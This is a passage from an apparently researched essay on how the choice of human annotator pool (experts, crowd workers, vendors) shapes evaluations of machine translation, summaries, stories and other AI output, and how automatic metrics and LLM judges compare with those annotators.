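In an early comparison of crowd workers and professionals, published in 2021, Freitag and colleagues took the professionals' MQM scores as the standard and found that almost all the metrics entered at WMT in 2020 agreed with the professionals' ranking of systems more closely than WMT's own human scores did. By the published scores, WMT's annotators ordered 14 of the 21 pairs of English–German machine systems as the professionals did, while the metrics' average Kendall correlation of 0.637 corresponds to about 17 pairs. The difference was smaller for Chinese–English, where WMT's annotators matched the professionals on 18 of 28 pairs and the average metric matched them on about 20.

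According to the abstract, metrics can outperform crowd workers. However, only the Chinese–English scores came from crowd workers, and the WMT scores were at a disadvantage partly because they had fewer ratings per segment.

The choice of pool also changed which metrics looked good. For Chinese–English, simple metrics such as BLEU had an average correlation of 0.514 with the crowd's ranking, above the average of 0.309 for all metrics. Their average correlation with the professionals' ranking was 0.343, below the overall average of 0.443. The crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference, as these metrics do, so they may have shared the metrics' bias toward the reference's wording. With only eight systems, the correlations were typically not significant.

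A more serious fault appeared when Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the systems being ranked. The metrics' average correlation with the professionals' English–German ranking fell from 0.637 to 0.123, because the professionals ranked the human translations clearly above the machine ones and the metrics did not. With WMT's scores as the standard, the English–German correlation fell only slightly, from 0.436 to 0.387, and the Chinese–English correlation rose from 0.309 to 0.426. Someone relying on WMT's scores would have had little reason to suspect that the metrics undervalued human translation.

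Language models may instead agree more with less expert annotators. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets from many language tasks. On the datasets with graded scores, every model correlated more with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, but call this speculative.

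The difference is hard to attribute to expertise because the expert and non-expert scores mostly come from different datasets. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was 0.63 on WMT's English–German data from 2020 and 0.22 on the data from 2023, so the dataset alone can make a large difference. Freitag and colleagues ran a better test by having both kinds of annotator judge the same translations, and the metrics agreed more with the professionals than with the non-experts. But those metrics were not general language models, and the professionals' scores were averages of more ratings.

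### Human annotators as contestants

To test the claim that metrics evaluate as well as humans, Proietti and colleagues ranked human annotators alongside metrics. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024, each with one set of professional MQM annotations as the ground truth. The human evaluations they ranked were other MQM annotations, professionals' scores on the 7-point scale, DA+SQM scores and ESA scores. They excluded crowdsourced scores.

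The table shows the best human and the best metric on each test set. "Systems" is soft pairwise accuracy, and "segments" is the share of pairs of translations of the same segment that the human or metric put in the same order as the key.

| Test set | Systems, human | Systems, metric | Segments, human | Segments, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 96.5% | 86.8% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
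| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1% | 72.6% | 55.7% | 50.7% |
| 2022 English–German | 94.5% | 94.9% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2% | 87.7% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5% | 94.5% | 58.4% | 62.5% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5% | 93.2% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1% | 86.1% | 63.8% | 69.2% |

People were clearly ahead in 2020, but from 2022 the best metrics roughly matched or beat them. This doesn't mean that the annotators got worse, because the 2020 comparison included mostly older metrics. Proietti and colleagues excluded newer metrics from test sets that developers had used to train them.

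Whether automatic metrics beat human annotators depends heavily on which annotators they are compared with. On the 2022 English–German systems, the DA+SQM annotators scored 66.6%, barely above BLEU's 65.0%, and 22 of the 25 metrics beat them. Only one metric beat both sets of MQM annotators. The protocol doesn't reliably predict which annotators will score higher, because on the English–Chinese systems from the same year, the DA+SQM annotators (83.0%) beat one of the MQM sets (80.8%).

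Changing the human ratings used as the key also changes which metric ranks first. For 2023 English–German, GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, ordered 59.2% of segment-level pairs correctly with an MQM key but 43.1% with a DA+SQM key. CometKiwi-XXL, which outputs a continuous score, rose from 56.4% to 59.7% and took first place. Ties probably explain much of this. MQM penalties often tie, while DA+SQM scores, which run from 0 to 100, seldom do, so a metric that gives many translations the same penalty can't reproduce the DA+SQM order. When ranking whole systems, both metrics stayed in the top significance cluster with either key.

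Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that metrics have reached human parity. They point out that the segment-level measure may favour continuous scores, that some of the human annotations may be poor and that the tests may be too easy. On the 2024 English–Spanish data, a metric that assesses only the fluency of the translation ordered 66.4% of segment-level pairs correctly, compared with 63.8% for the ESA annotators. Since a metric can score this well without considering the source text, the test provides little evidence of who judges translations well.

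They also warn that a metric can score highly by imitating the annotators who produced the reference ratings. In 2024, Finkelstein and colleagues achieved exceptionally high agreement by tuning a metric to the annotators. Human evaluators can have a similar advantage, since the strongest ones in 2022 and 2023 came from the same company's annotation campaigns as the reference ratings. The 2024 ESA annotators used a different protocol from the reference ratings, and the best metric beat them at evaluating whole systems by a wider margin than in any other test set.

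### When annotators disagree with each other

Apple's study, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, shows how far a model's apparent standing depends on the people beside it. Almaghout and colleagues replaced one round of human scores with a model's and checked whether Krippendorff's alpha rose or fell. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models overall, the results differed sharply between two sets of annotators:

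| | Model significantly ahead | Humans significantly ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's vendor, MQM, 70 language pairs | 25 | 7 | 38 |
| WMT 2025, ESA, 44 combinations of language pair and text type | 8 | 20 | 16 |

GPT-OSS-120B was ahead in 25 cases and behind in 11 with the vendor's annotators, but ahead in only 3 and behind in 32 with WMT's. Most of the models' wins were in language pairs without English, where the vendor's annotators agreed least with each other.

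An automatic evaluator can compare better with human annotators when the humans agree less with each other. On WMT's 2023 MQM data, F1 for major errors was 0.45 between human annotators and 0.43 between Gemini and the humans. On Apple's data, the figures were 0.20 and 0.24. Gemini's agreement with humans fell by nearly half, yet it went from slightly below the agreement between humans to slightly above it. For minor errors, humans agreed more with each other than with Gemini in both datasets.

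High agreement among human annotators can also reveal a real failure in automatic evaluators. In the Egyptian Arabic task, both the annotators and the models were instructed to score translations in Modern Standard Arabic as zero. The models scored them highly anyway, and their alpha with the humans was negative.

Almaghout and colleagues caution against replacing inconsistent annotators just because a model outperforms them. They also note that finding no significant difference between a model and a person does not show that the two are equivalent. With at most 200 passages per language pair, a fairly large difference could go undetected.

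Human agreement, the benchmark for automatic metrics, can vary by subject as well as by language. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) had the same annotators within each of three language pairs mark news and two kinds of technical text. The metrics seemed robust on the unfamiliar technical texts, with agreement of up to 0.69, but this largely disappeared once the analysis took human agreement into account. If people agree with each other more on the new texts, a metric whose agreement stays the same has fallen behind the human benchmark.

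### False alarms that an expert would also raise

*Beyond Prompts* has the clearest example of precision collapsing. Yandex built the evaluator ORBIT-SC, which sends GPT-5.4 a short version of the RATE instructions and two annotated examples. Yandex developed it on English–Russian, then tested it unchanged against public annotations for other language pairs. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of marks ORBIT-SC made for each mark in the key.

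| Key | ORBIT-SC precision | ORBIT-SC recall | Second human's precision | Second human's recall | ORBIT-SC marks per key mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, MQM | 37.1% | 41.5% | 40.7% | 31.8% | 1.1 |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 49.5% | 50.6% | 41.5% | 44.5% | 1.0 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 22.1% | 39.6% | 36.0% | 21.8% | 1.8 |
| English–Italian, ESA | 11.6% | 60.1% | 20.3% | 25.5% | 5.2 |
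| English–Chinese, ESA | 10.7% | 61.5% | 18.1% | 15.5% | 5.7 |

ORBIT-SC made about five marks for every one in the Italian key, so its precision could not have exceeded about 19% even if it had found every error in the key. The researchers attribute the low precision to ESA's sparser marks, but the languages, translation systems and texts also changed. GPT-5.4 might be worse at judging Italian than German, although it did equally badly against the English–Chinese key. The 2025 translations might also be better than those from 2023, in which case there would be fewer real errors to find and many of the extra marks would be false alarms.

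Yandex's English–Russian data show that a sparse answer key alone can produce figures this low. Against an expert's marks, WMT's annotators had a precision of 61.9% and a recall of 12.3%. If the WMT annotators' marks were the key instead, the two numbers would swap. The expert would have a precision of about 12% and a recall of about 62%, so most of the expert's marks would count as false alarms. These figures are almost the same as ORBIT-SC's results for Italian, but they come from a professional translator who marked the same translations as the WMT annotators.

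This doesn't prove that ORBIT-SC's extra Italian marks were right. The Italian key also seems unreliable, since a second annotator who made only 1.3 times as many marks matched it with a precision of 20.3%. Italian experts could settle the question by judging a sample of ORBIT-SC's unmatched marks mixed with human marks, without knowing which were which.

In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) rescored the automatic evaluators entered at WMT in 2025. The evaluators averaged 21.6% precision and 17.0% recall against MQM annotations, compared with 10.2% precision and 20.6% recall against ESA annotations. They suggest that sparse ESA marks may explain the difference, but the two protocols covered different language pairs, which may also have affected the scores.

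### What counts as finding the same error

The claim that a model performs like an expert also depends on the matching rule. On English–Russian, ORBIT-SC had an F1 of 48.7 against the experts' marks, compared with 45.5 for another expert. ORBIT-MC, which is more expensive and merges reports from three models, reached 52.1. All eight automatic evaluators in the main comparison beat WMT's annotators (20.6), but only these two beat an expert. Neither matched an expert at choosing the better of two translations by their error marks (67.0% and 69.3% against 75.3%).

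These F1 scores count two marks as a match if they share one character. Perrella and colleagues object that this rule favours evaluators that mark long stretches of text. They extended four language models' marks at both ends, which made the marks less precise but raised the scores. They recommend partial credit instead, where precision credit is the share of the evaluator's mark that overlaps with the human's, and recall credit is the share of the human's mark that the evaluator covered.

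In Yandex's comparison, ORBIT-SC scores above the expert without partial credit but below with it. The expert's F1 falls from 45.5 to about 40, while ORBIT-SC's falls from 48.7 to about 35, mainly because its marks extend beyond the experts' marks. Versions using Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also fall below the expert after scoring above.

Yandex's researchers prefer the lenient rule because they want to know whether an evaluator found the error, and people often disagree about where an error starts and ends. That is reasonable, but a rule that rewards longer marks isn't neutral between people and models. When GPT-5.4 decided which marks described the same error, the expert scored 53.1 and the three single-call versions scored between 51.7 and 54.1. This evidence is imperfect because GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, but it seems fairest to call the result a rough tie with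 a single expert.

Averaging F1 across segments can reward an evaluator for marking nothing, because a segment with no marks in either the evaluator's output or the key counts as a perfect 1. If an evaluator never marked anything, its average F1 would equal the share of unmarked segments in the key. In the MQM test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined, this share ranged from 18.9% to 77%, so such an evaluator would score between 0.19 and 0.77. It would score zero if researchers pooled all the marks before calculating F1.

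The rankings of real evaluators changed greatly depending on whether marks were pooled or scores were averaged segment by segment. With partial credit and pooled marks, the WMT entry AutoLQA41 came last of 13, with a recall of 5.8%. With segment-by-segment averaging, it came first, and Qwen3 235B, the best evaluator on pooled marks, fell to tenth. A sparse pool makes this problem worse because it leaves more segments unmarked.

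Using partial credit and pooled marks, Perrella and colleagues also compared people with four language models on test sets from 2022 and 2023. Each test set had two human evaluators, and six of these eight beat every model. The largest lead was 12.5 F1 points, on the 2022 English–German set. Proietti and colleagues had found that metrics matched or beat people on much of the same data. Perrella and colleagues suggest that the results differ because scores don't show whether an evaluator marked the right location. An evaluator that misses one major error and invents another gives the same penalty as one that found the right error. The models and metrics also differed between the two studies, so the change from scores to marks may be only part of the reason.

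### Evaluators that learn from a pool

Annotators can affect how an evaluator behaves as well as how it is graded, because developers often put annotated examples in the prompt. In *Beyond Prompts*, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 39.3 without examples. With examples from WMT's 2025 ESA data, its average over three runs fell to 37.0, and every run was below 39.3. Yandex's experts had converted these annotations to RATE's categories and severities, but had not added the errors that WMT's annotators missed. Examples from a single expert gave an F1 of 38.8. The marking improved consistently only with examples that several experts had agreed on.

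The researchers attribute the drop to noisy examples that misled the model about what counts as an error. But the drop is small, and Yandex's own experts produced the answer key, so examples from another pool would probably match it less well even if their marks were good. The WMT examples did improve ranking, with the model choosing the more accurate translation in 64.5% of pairs, up from 60.3%. Sparsely marked examples may thus help a model compare translations while making it less likely to mark every error in them.

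An automatic evaluator can also influence the annotators. In a separate trial, Yandex's experts marked 5.60 errors per segment on their own and 7.04 after reading ORBIT-MC's reports, which listed 8.09 per segment. Some of the added marks were probably errors that the experts had overlooked, but reference annotations made this way would still favour ORBIT-MC over a rival whose reports the experts had never seen.

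## Expert and lay raters of other AI output

Stories, medical advice and business reports have no source text to check them against, as translations do, so two people can disagree about them without either having overlooked anything. In several studies, experts and lay people judged the same AI output of these kinds. Other studies measured how much experts agree with each other.

### Stories rated by crowd workers and English teachers

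Around 2020, researchers often paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to score the output of story-writing models. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers that had used such workers to judge stories, puns and other open-ended text, and found no mention of the workers' qualifications in 32 of the papers.

They then tested whether workers' scores could separate human stories from those of GPT-2, an early language model whose text often strayed from the prompt. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with one story by a human and one by GPT-2. Three English teachers and several groups of workers from English-speaking countries scored the stories from 1 to 5, with three scores per story. Three groups of workers scored the human stories on different days, so the first row of the table has ranges.

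| | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Workers who saw one story at a time scored the human-written stories as little as 0.02 points above GPT-2's for relevance, depending on the day. Teachers scored the human-written stories 1.28 points above GPT-2's.

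The teachers' coherence scores showed a larger gap between human and GPT-2 stories than the workers' did, more because the teachers scored human stories higher than because they were stricter with GPT-2's. Their average for GPT-2's stories (3.73) was almost the same as the workers' (3.82). This is hard to see in the paper's text, which compares the teachers' 3.73 with 4.11, a score workers gave to human stories.

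Part of the difference between teachers and workers came from the study design. The same teachers scored both kinds of story, a week apart, but workers who scored GPT-2's stories had no human ones to compare them with. When workers saw both stories together, the gap between their relevance scores for human and GPT-2 stories grew to 0.79 points, more than 60% of the teachers' gap. In the literary translation study, changing the task also closed most of the gap between students and professionals.

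Haste explains some of the rest. Karpinska and colleagues calculated how long workers really spent on each story from the time between their submissions. Excluding everyone with a median under 40 seconds per story would have removed 42% of the ratings on average. One worker had a median of 13 seconds. The teachers also reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two.

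The teachers agreed no better than the workers about the human stories, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. For coherence, alpha was 0.14 for the teachers and 0.14 for the workers on the first day. But all three teachers gave the same score to 25% of the stories, compared with 16.5% for the workers. This difference has little effect on alpha because alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the teachers scored most human stories so highly that they would often have matched by chance. For the relevance of GPT-2's stories, which varied more, alpha was 0.54 for the teachers and 0.10 for the workers.

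Two of the teachers later met to discuss the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. In about 20% of cases, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier score. They reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Some of their disagreement had therefore been due to oversight, although they may also have reached consensus on some stories out of politeness.

Three teachers from the researchers' own circle are a very small sample, but three certified teachers hired through the freelance platform Upwork produced the same pattern and agreed with each other more. Using crowd workers saved a modest amount of money. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers.

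### Telling human from machine text

The question of whether a person or a model wrote a text has a correct answer, so researchers can measure raters' accuracy as well as their agreement. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether each of five texts was written by a person or a language model. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes. Workers who judged GPT-2's texts were right 57.9% of the time, and those who judged GPT-3's were right 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

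Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers, all judging GPT-3's texts:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, one human and one machine text each | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement overall, but not for stories, news or recipes separately. Training had a larger effect on what workers paid attention to. It shifted their focus toward content, which was more sensible, though they still couldn't find much. In samples of their explanations, the share of remarks about content rose from 25% to 50% with practice texts, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

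Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Workers who had read the advice and were judging stories had the highest alpha, 0.11, but were right exactly half the time.

These trainings took minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about longer courses. Some people have since learned to recognize AI text without any course. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired nine freelancers through Upwork to judge 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four who rarely used language models for writing were right about 52% of the time, like the 2021 workers, while the five who often did were right about 94% of the time. The first four were nearly as confident, with an average certainty of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the other five.

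The gap is too large to be due to chance in which articles were chosen, but Russell and colleagues chose their experts partly by performance. One of the first five people they tried was almost perfect, so they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. These five then judged 240 more articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 in total.

That majority vote hides how far one expert's detection rate fell. This expert caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of those from a newer model, o1-pro, and none once the model had instructions to sound more human. Familiarity with one generation of models may not carry over to the next, so a pool selected this way needs regular retesting.

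### Summaries of news articles

The clearest case of expert and lay raters measuring different things comes from a study of summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts had written research papers or a thesis on summarisation. The workers came from English-speaking countries, had at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour.

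The workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did (alpha of 0.49 versus 0.41), but the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

Random error in the crowd's scores can't easily explain this, because averaging reduces it. If one person's score has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ people's scores has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If we treat alpha as $r$, the average of five workers' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.83, so a second crowd should have produced much the same averages. The workers were apparently responding to the same thing, which wasn't what the experts meant by quality.

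Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers' ratings went wrong because they formed one overall impression of a summary and let it colour all four scores. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0, the top score, for consistency, since it was accurate but badly written. The workers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. For a good summary of the same article, the experts gave 5.0 on all four scales and the workers gave between 3.4 and 3.8.

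The experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round, in which they saw their colleagues' scores and reconsidered their own where the two were far apart. Part of the rise may therefore be conformity. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they encouraged the experts to stay critical. The first-round figure is fairer for comparing experts with the crowd, because the crowd had no second round.

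A test with planted errors is better evidence that crowd workers miss errors. Before its study of long summaries, *LongEval* (2023) tested candidate annotators on detecting errors that the researchers had inserted. Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master's" qualification were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The freelancers agreed more and were right more often, but the groups differed in platform, pay and writing experience, so the test can't show which of these mattered.

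According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), most recent collections of human judgments for testing summary metrics still rely on crowd workers. The paper also cites a 2022 survey that found only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described any quality control.

### Creative writing and differences of taste

A cliché is harder to classify than a planted error, which is wrong whoever reads it. Some readers dislike clichés, some don't notice them and others enjoy them. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had two groups compare the same passages: 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants.

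Each pair contained two unlabeled passages of up to 450 words imitating a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by AI. Readers chose the better-written passage. In a separate task, they also saw a real passage by the author and chose the closer imitation. In 150 pairs, the AI was GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and 20 sample passages. In another 90, it was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the author's complete works.

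| Share choosing the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which make preferences look stronger than ordinary odds do. For the quality of prompted AI, the trained writers' ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing. This ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's. Because one wins whenever the other loses, the ratio counts the preference twice, and its square root gives the ordinary odds. The trained writers therefore chose the human passage about 2.8 times as often as the AI's. The same conversion reproduces the published shares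 for the fine-tuned model and gives the first two rows of the table.

The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted AI writing. General readers significantly preferred the AI's passages, whereas they would have split about evenly if they had seen no difference.

Two explanations remain. General readers may have noticed the clichés and not minded them, which is a difference of taste. Or they may have noticed only the smooth sentences and missed clichés they would have disliked if someone had pointed them out. The more machine-like a passage scored on Pangram, a program that detects AI text, the less the trained writers liked it. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers' preferences varied much less with the score. This fits both explanations, because readers who miss clichés and readers who don't mind them would make the same choices.

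The teachers' meeting suggests a way to tell whether readers overlooked something or have different taste. Researchers could show readers the passages again, with the disputed phrases highlighted and the trained writers' objections beside them. Readers who change their minds had probably overlooked something, and those who keep their original view have different taste. A control group should see objections to harmless phrases, since some people will defer to any expert.

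The question about style is closer to a factual one, because raters had a real passage by the author on screen. When the AI imitation came from a prompted model, trained writers clearly preferred the human imitation but general readers split evenly, which looks more like missed differences. General readers could apparently still recognise a good imitation, since they chose the fine-tuned model's 80% of the time.

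The trained writers weren't neutral judges either, because they had written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but people from similar programmes may share ideas about what good prose looks like, which could explain some of their preference for human writing.

For prompted AI, the writers also agreed with each other about quality far more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. But three writers judged each pair, compared with 19 general readers. Treating kappa as $r$ in the reliability formula gives a reliability of 0.68 for the average of three writers and 0.62 for the average of 19 general readers. The 19 general readers together therefore give nearly as repeatable a verdict on each pair as the three writers, even though any two of them barely agree.

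Whose verdict matters depends on what the evaluation is for. A publisher trying to predict sales has good reason to ask general readers, while a developer checking whether a model overuses stock phrases should ask people who notice them. Averaging the two groups' scores would produce a number near the middle that doesn't represent either group's judgment.

### Agreement among professionals

Experts who judge work from their own occupation often disagree too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation chose between an AI's work and a human professional's without knowing which was which, typically spending over an hour on each comparison. Their average agreement was 70.8%.

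This figure is less impressive than it sounds because graders answering at random would also score well above zero. Patwardhan and colleagues score each grader's answer as 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for preferring the human's work. Agreement is one minus the difference between two graders' scores, so a grader who prefers the AI's work and one who calls a tie have 50% agreement. Two people answering at random would average 50% agreement if they never used ties, and 56% if they used all three answers equally often.

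Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because graders could easily see that the human's work was better. As models approach professional quality, the choices get harder and agreement should fall, even if the graders are as good as before.

Physicians disagree even when they apply yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, asks physicians whether a chatbot's answer meets a stated criterion. OpenAI reported that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer.

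The reported agreement between pairs of physicians was about 78%. But physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to identify the sources of disagreement. They attribute 2.4% of the variance in judgments to physicians being generally strict or lenient, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to noise specific to the case. The last figure is too high. Their model has no separate term for cases, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers, on which physicians agree. The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs disagree. That rate is 0.22, so the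 variance within a case is 0.11, about 61% of the total variance of 0.18.

Physicians differed little in how often they said yes, whereas Google's trained translators differed widely in the penalties they gave. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Rescaling each physician's judgments would therefore barely reduce disagreement.

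The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context as when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on disagreement. Physicians seem able to agree that an answer handles an uncertain diagnosis well, but have more trouble when they must first guess what the user meant. Clearer messages might therefore help, but most of the disagreement would remain, because unclear messages explain only about 3% of its variance.

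Agreement can be lower still when experts give an overall score without practising together first. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored 75 "skills", packaged instructions that AI agents follow in medical research. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that also falls when one rater is stricter than the other, was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.49). Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and in one case by more than 50. They gave the same final verdict on 37% of the skills. Because there were only two experts, one unusual rater could account for much of the disagreement.

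By contrast, *MKA* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement. This Google DeepMind benchmark consists of professional tasks that involve drawings, charts and photographs. Domain experts checked AI output against long lists of specific requirements, such as a calculated value falling within a stated tolerance. On a sample of 50 tasks, they agreed on 99.8% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.996.

*GDPval* and *MKA* both used professionals, so expertise alone can't explain the difference between 70.8% and 99.8%. The professionals also answered different questions. Checking whether a number is within tolerance takes little judgment, because whoever wrote the list has already decided which number is right, how much error to allow and how much weight to give it.

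Experts may disagree about the answer a checklist treats as correct. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compared figures that professional analysts had used in their own financial models. Their figures for the risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, matched within a set tolerance in 66% of comparisons. Their figures for the weighted average cost of capital, the estimated return a company must earn for its investors and lenders, matched in only 13%. Tripling the tolerance raised this to 56%. Graders using a checklist based on one analyst's estimate could therefore agree almost perfectly while failing work that many professionals would accept.

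Graders also differ when they write their own checklists. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people independently wrote grading criteria for the same business cases. Their lists varied in length even though they had the same reference solutions. Giving everyone a single list would hide such differences. Researchers could test their effect by having two experts write separate lists for the same tasks, grading the same AI output with both and comparing the resulting rankings. This would cost more than having extra people apply one list, but it would test how the criteria are written, which is where the experts' judgment matters most.

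### Recruitment platforms and vendors

Most lay pools come from a few online platforms, and these differ in quality. In 2021, Eyal Peer and colleagues gave the same questionnaires to people from Mechanical Turk, Prolific, CloudResearch and two commercial survey panels. Without screening, only Prolific's participants did well on all the main measures, which included attention, comprehension and honesty. With screening, CloudResearch's participants did too, but Mechanical Turk's still did badly. In 2023, Benjamin Douglas and colleagues also found that participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more attentive than those from Mechanical Turk. Individual responses were cheaper on Mechanical Turk, but the researchers had to discard so many that each usable one cost $4.36, compared with about $2 on Prolific or CloudResearch.

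These studies used questionnaires, so they show who reads instructions carefully. Careful reading is necessary for judging AI output but not sufficient. The general readers who compared literary passages were college graduates from Prolific with perfect records on the platform, and they still disagreed with trained writers.

Platform records can also be a weak filter. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of at least 98%, because the people who post tasks seldom reject work. Requiring a rate of 90% or 97% therefore excludes hardly anyone. Country filters help more, but some workers disguise their location.

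Even one platform with fixed filters doesn't supply a stable pool of workers. When Karpinska and colleagues repeated the same task with new workers on three days, alpha for grammar was 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18. A researcher who ran the task only on the second day could have concluded that workers can't agree about grammar.

Workers can now easily avoid reading by using a language model. In a small 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used one to write summaries they were paid to write themselves. Fewer workers may delegate choosing the better of two passages, since that takes less effort than writing a summary, but delegation is also harder to detect when workers submit only a choice.

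Older quality checks were not designed to detect raters who use chatbots. In 2021, Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of participants, mostly for explanations that were vague, copied or inconsistent with the answer. A chatbot could easily write an explanation that passes. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore ran readers' explanations through Pangram, an AI detector, and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them, as well as anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Someone who asked a chatbot which passage was better and then explained the choice in their own words could still pass these checks.

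If many annotators consult the same model, they will agree more, and an automatic evaluator based on that model will seem to match human judgment. High agreement in a lay pool would then be a reason to suspect this. One possible check is to include items that popular models are known to get wrong and see whether annotators make the same mistakes more often than people working under supervision.

Much less is public about the commercial vendors that supply many raters of AI output. Patwardhan and colleagues thank their "vendor partners" without naming them, so readers can't tell whether different companies supplied the graders for different occupations. Outside translation, no published study appears to have had annotators from several vendors judge the same AI output. The sixfold difference in error counts between two pools of English–German translators is therefore the best public indication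 of how much a change of vendor might matter, though nobody knows whether it is typical.

A developer that already buys annotation from two vendors could compare them cheaply by sending both the same few hundred outputs, including some with planted errors, and having them use identical instructions and software. Some developers may have done this privately. Vendors have little reason to publish a comparison they might lose, and their customers may not want to reveal that earlier evaluations depended on which vendor they hired.
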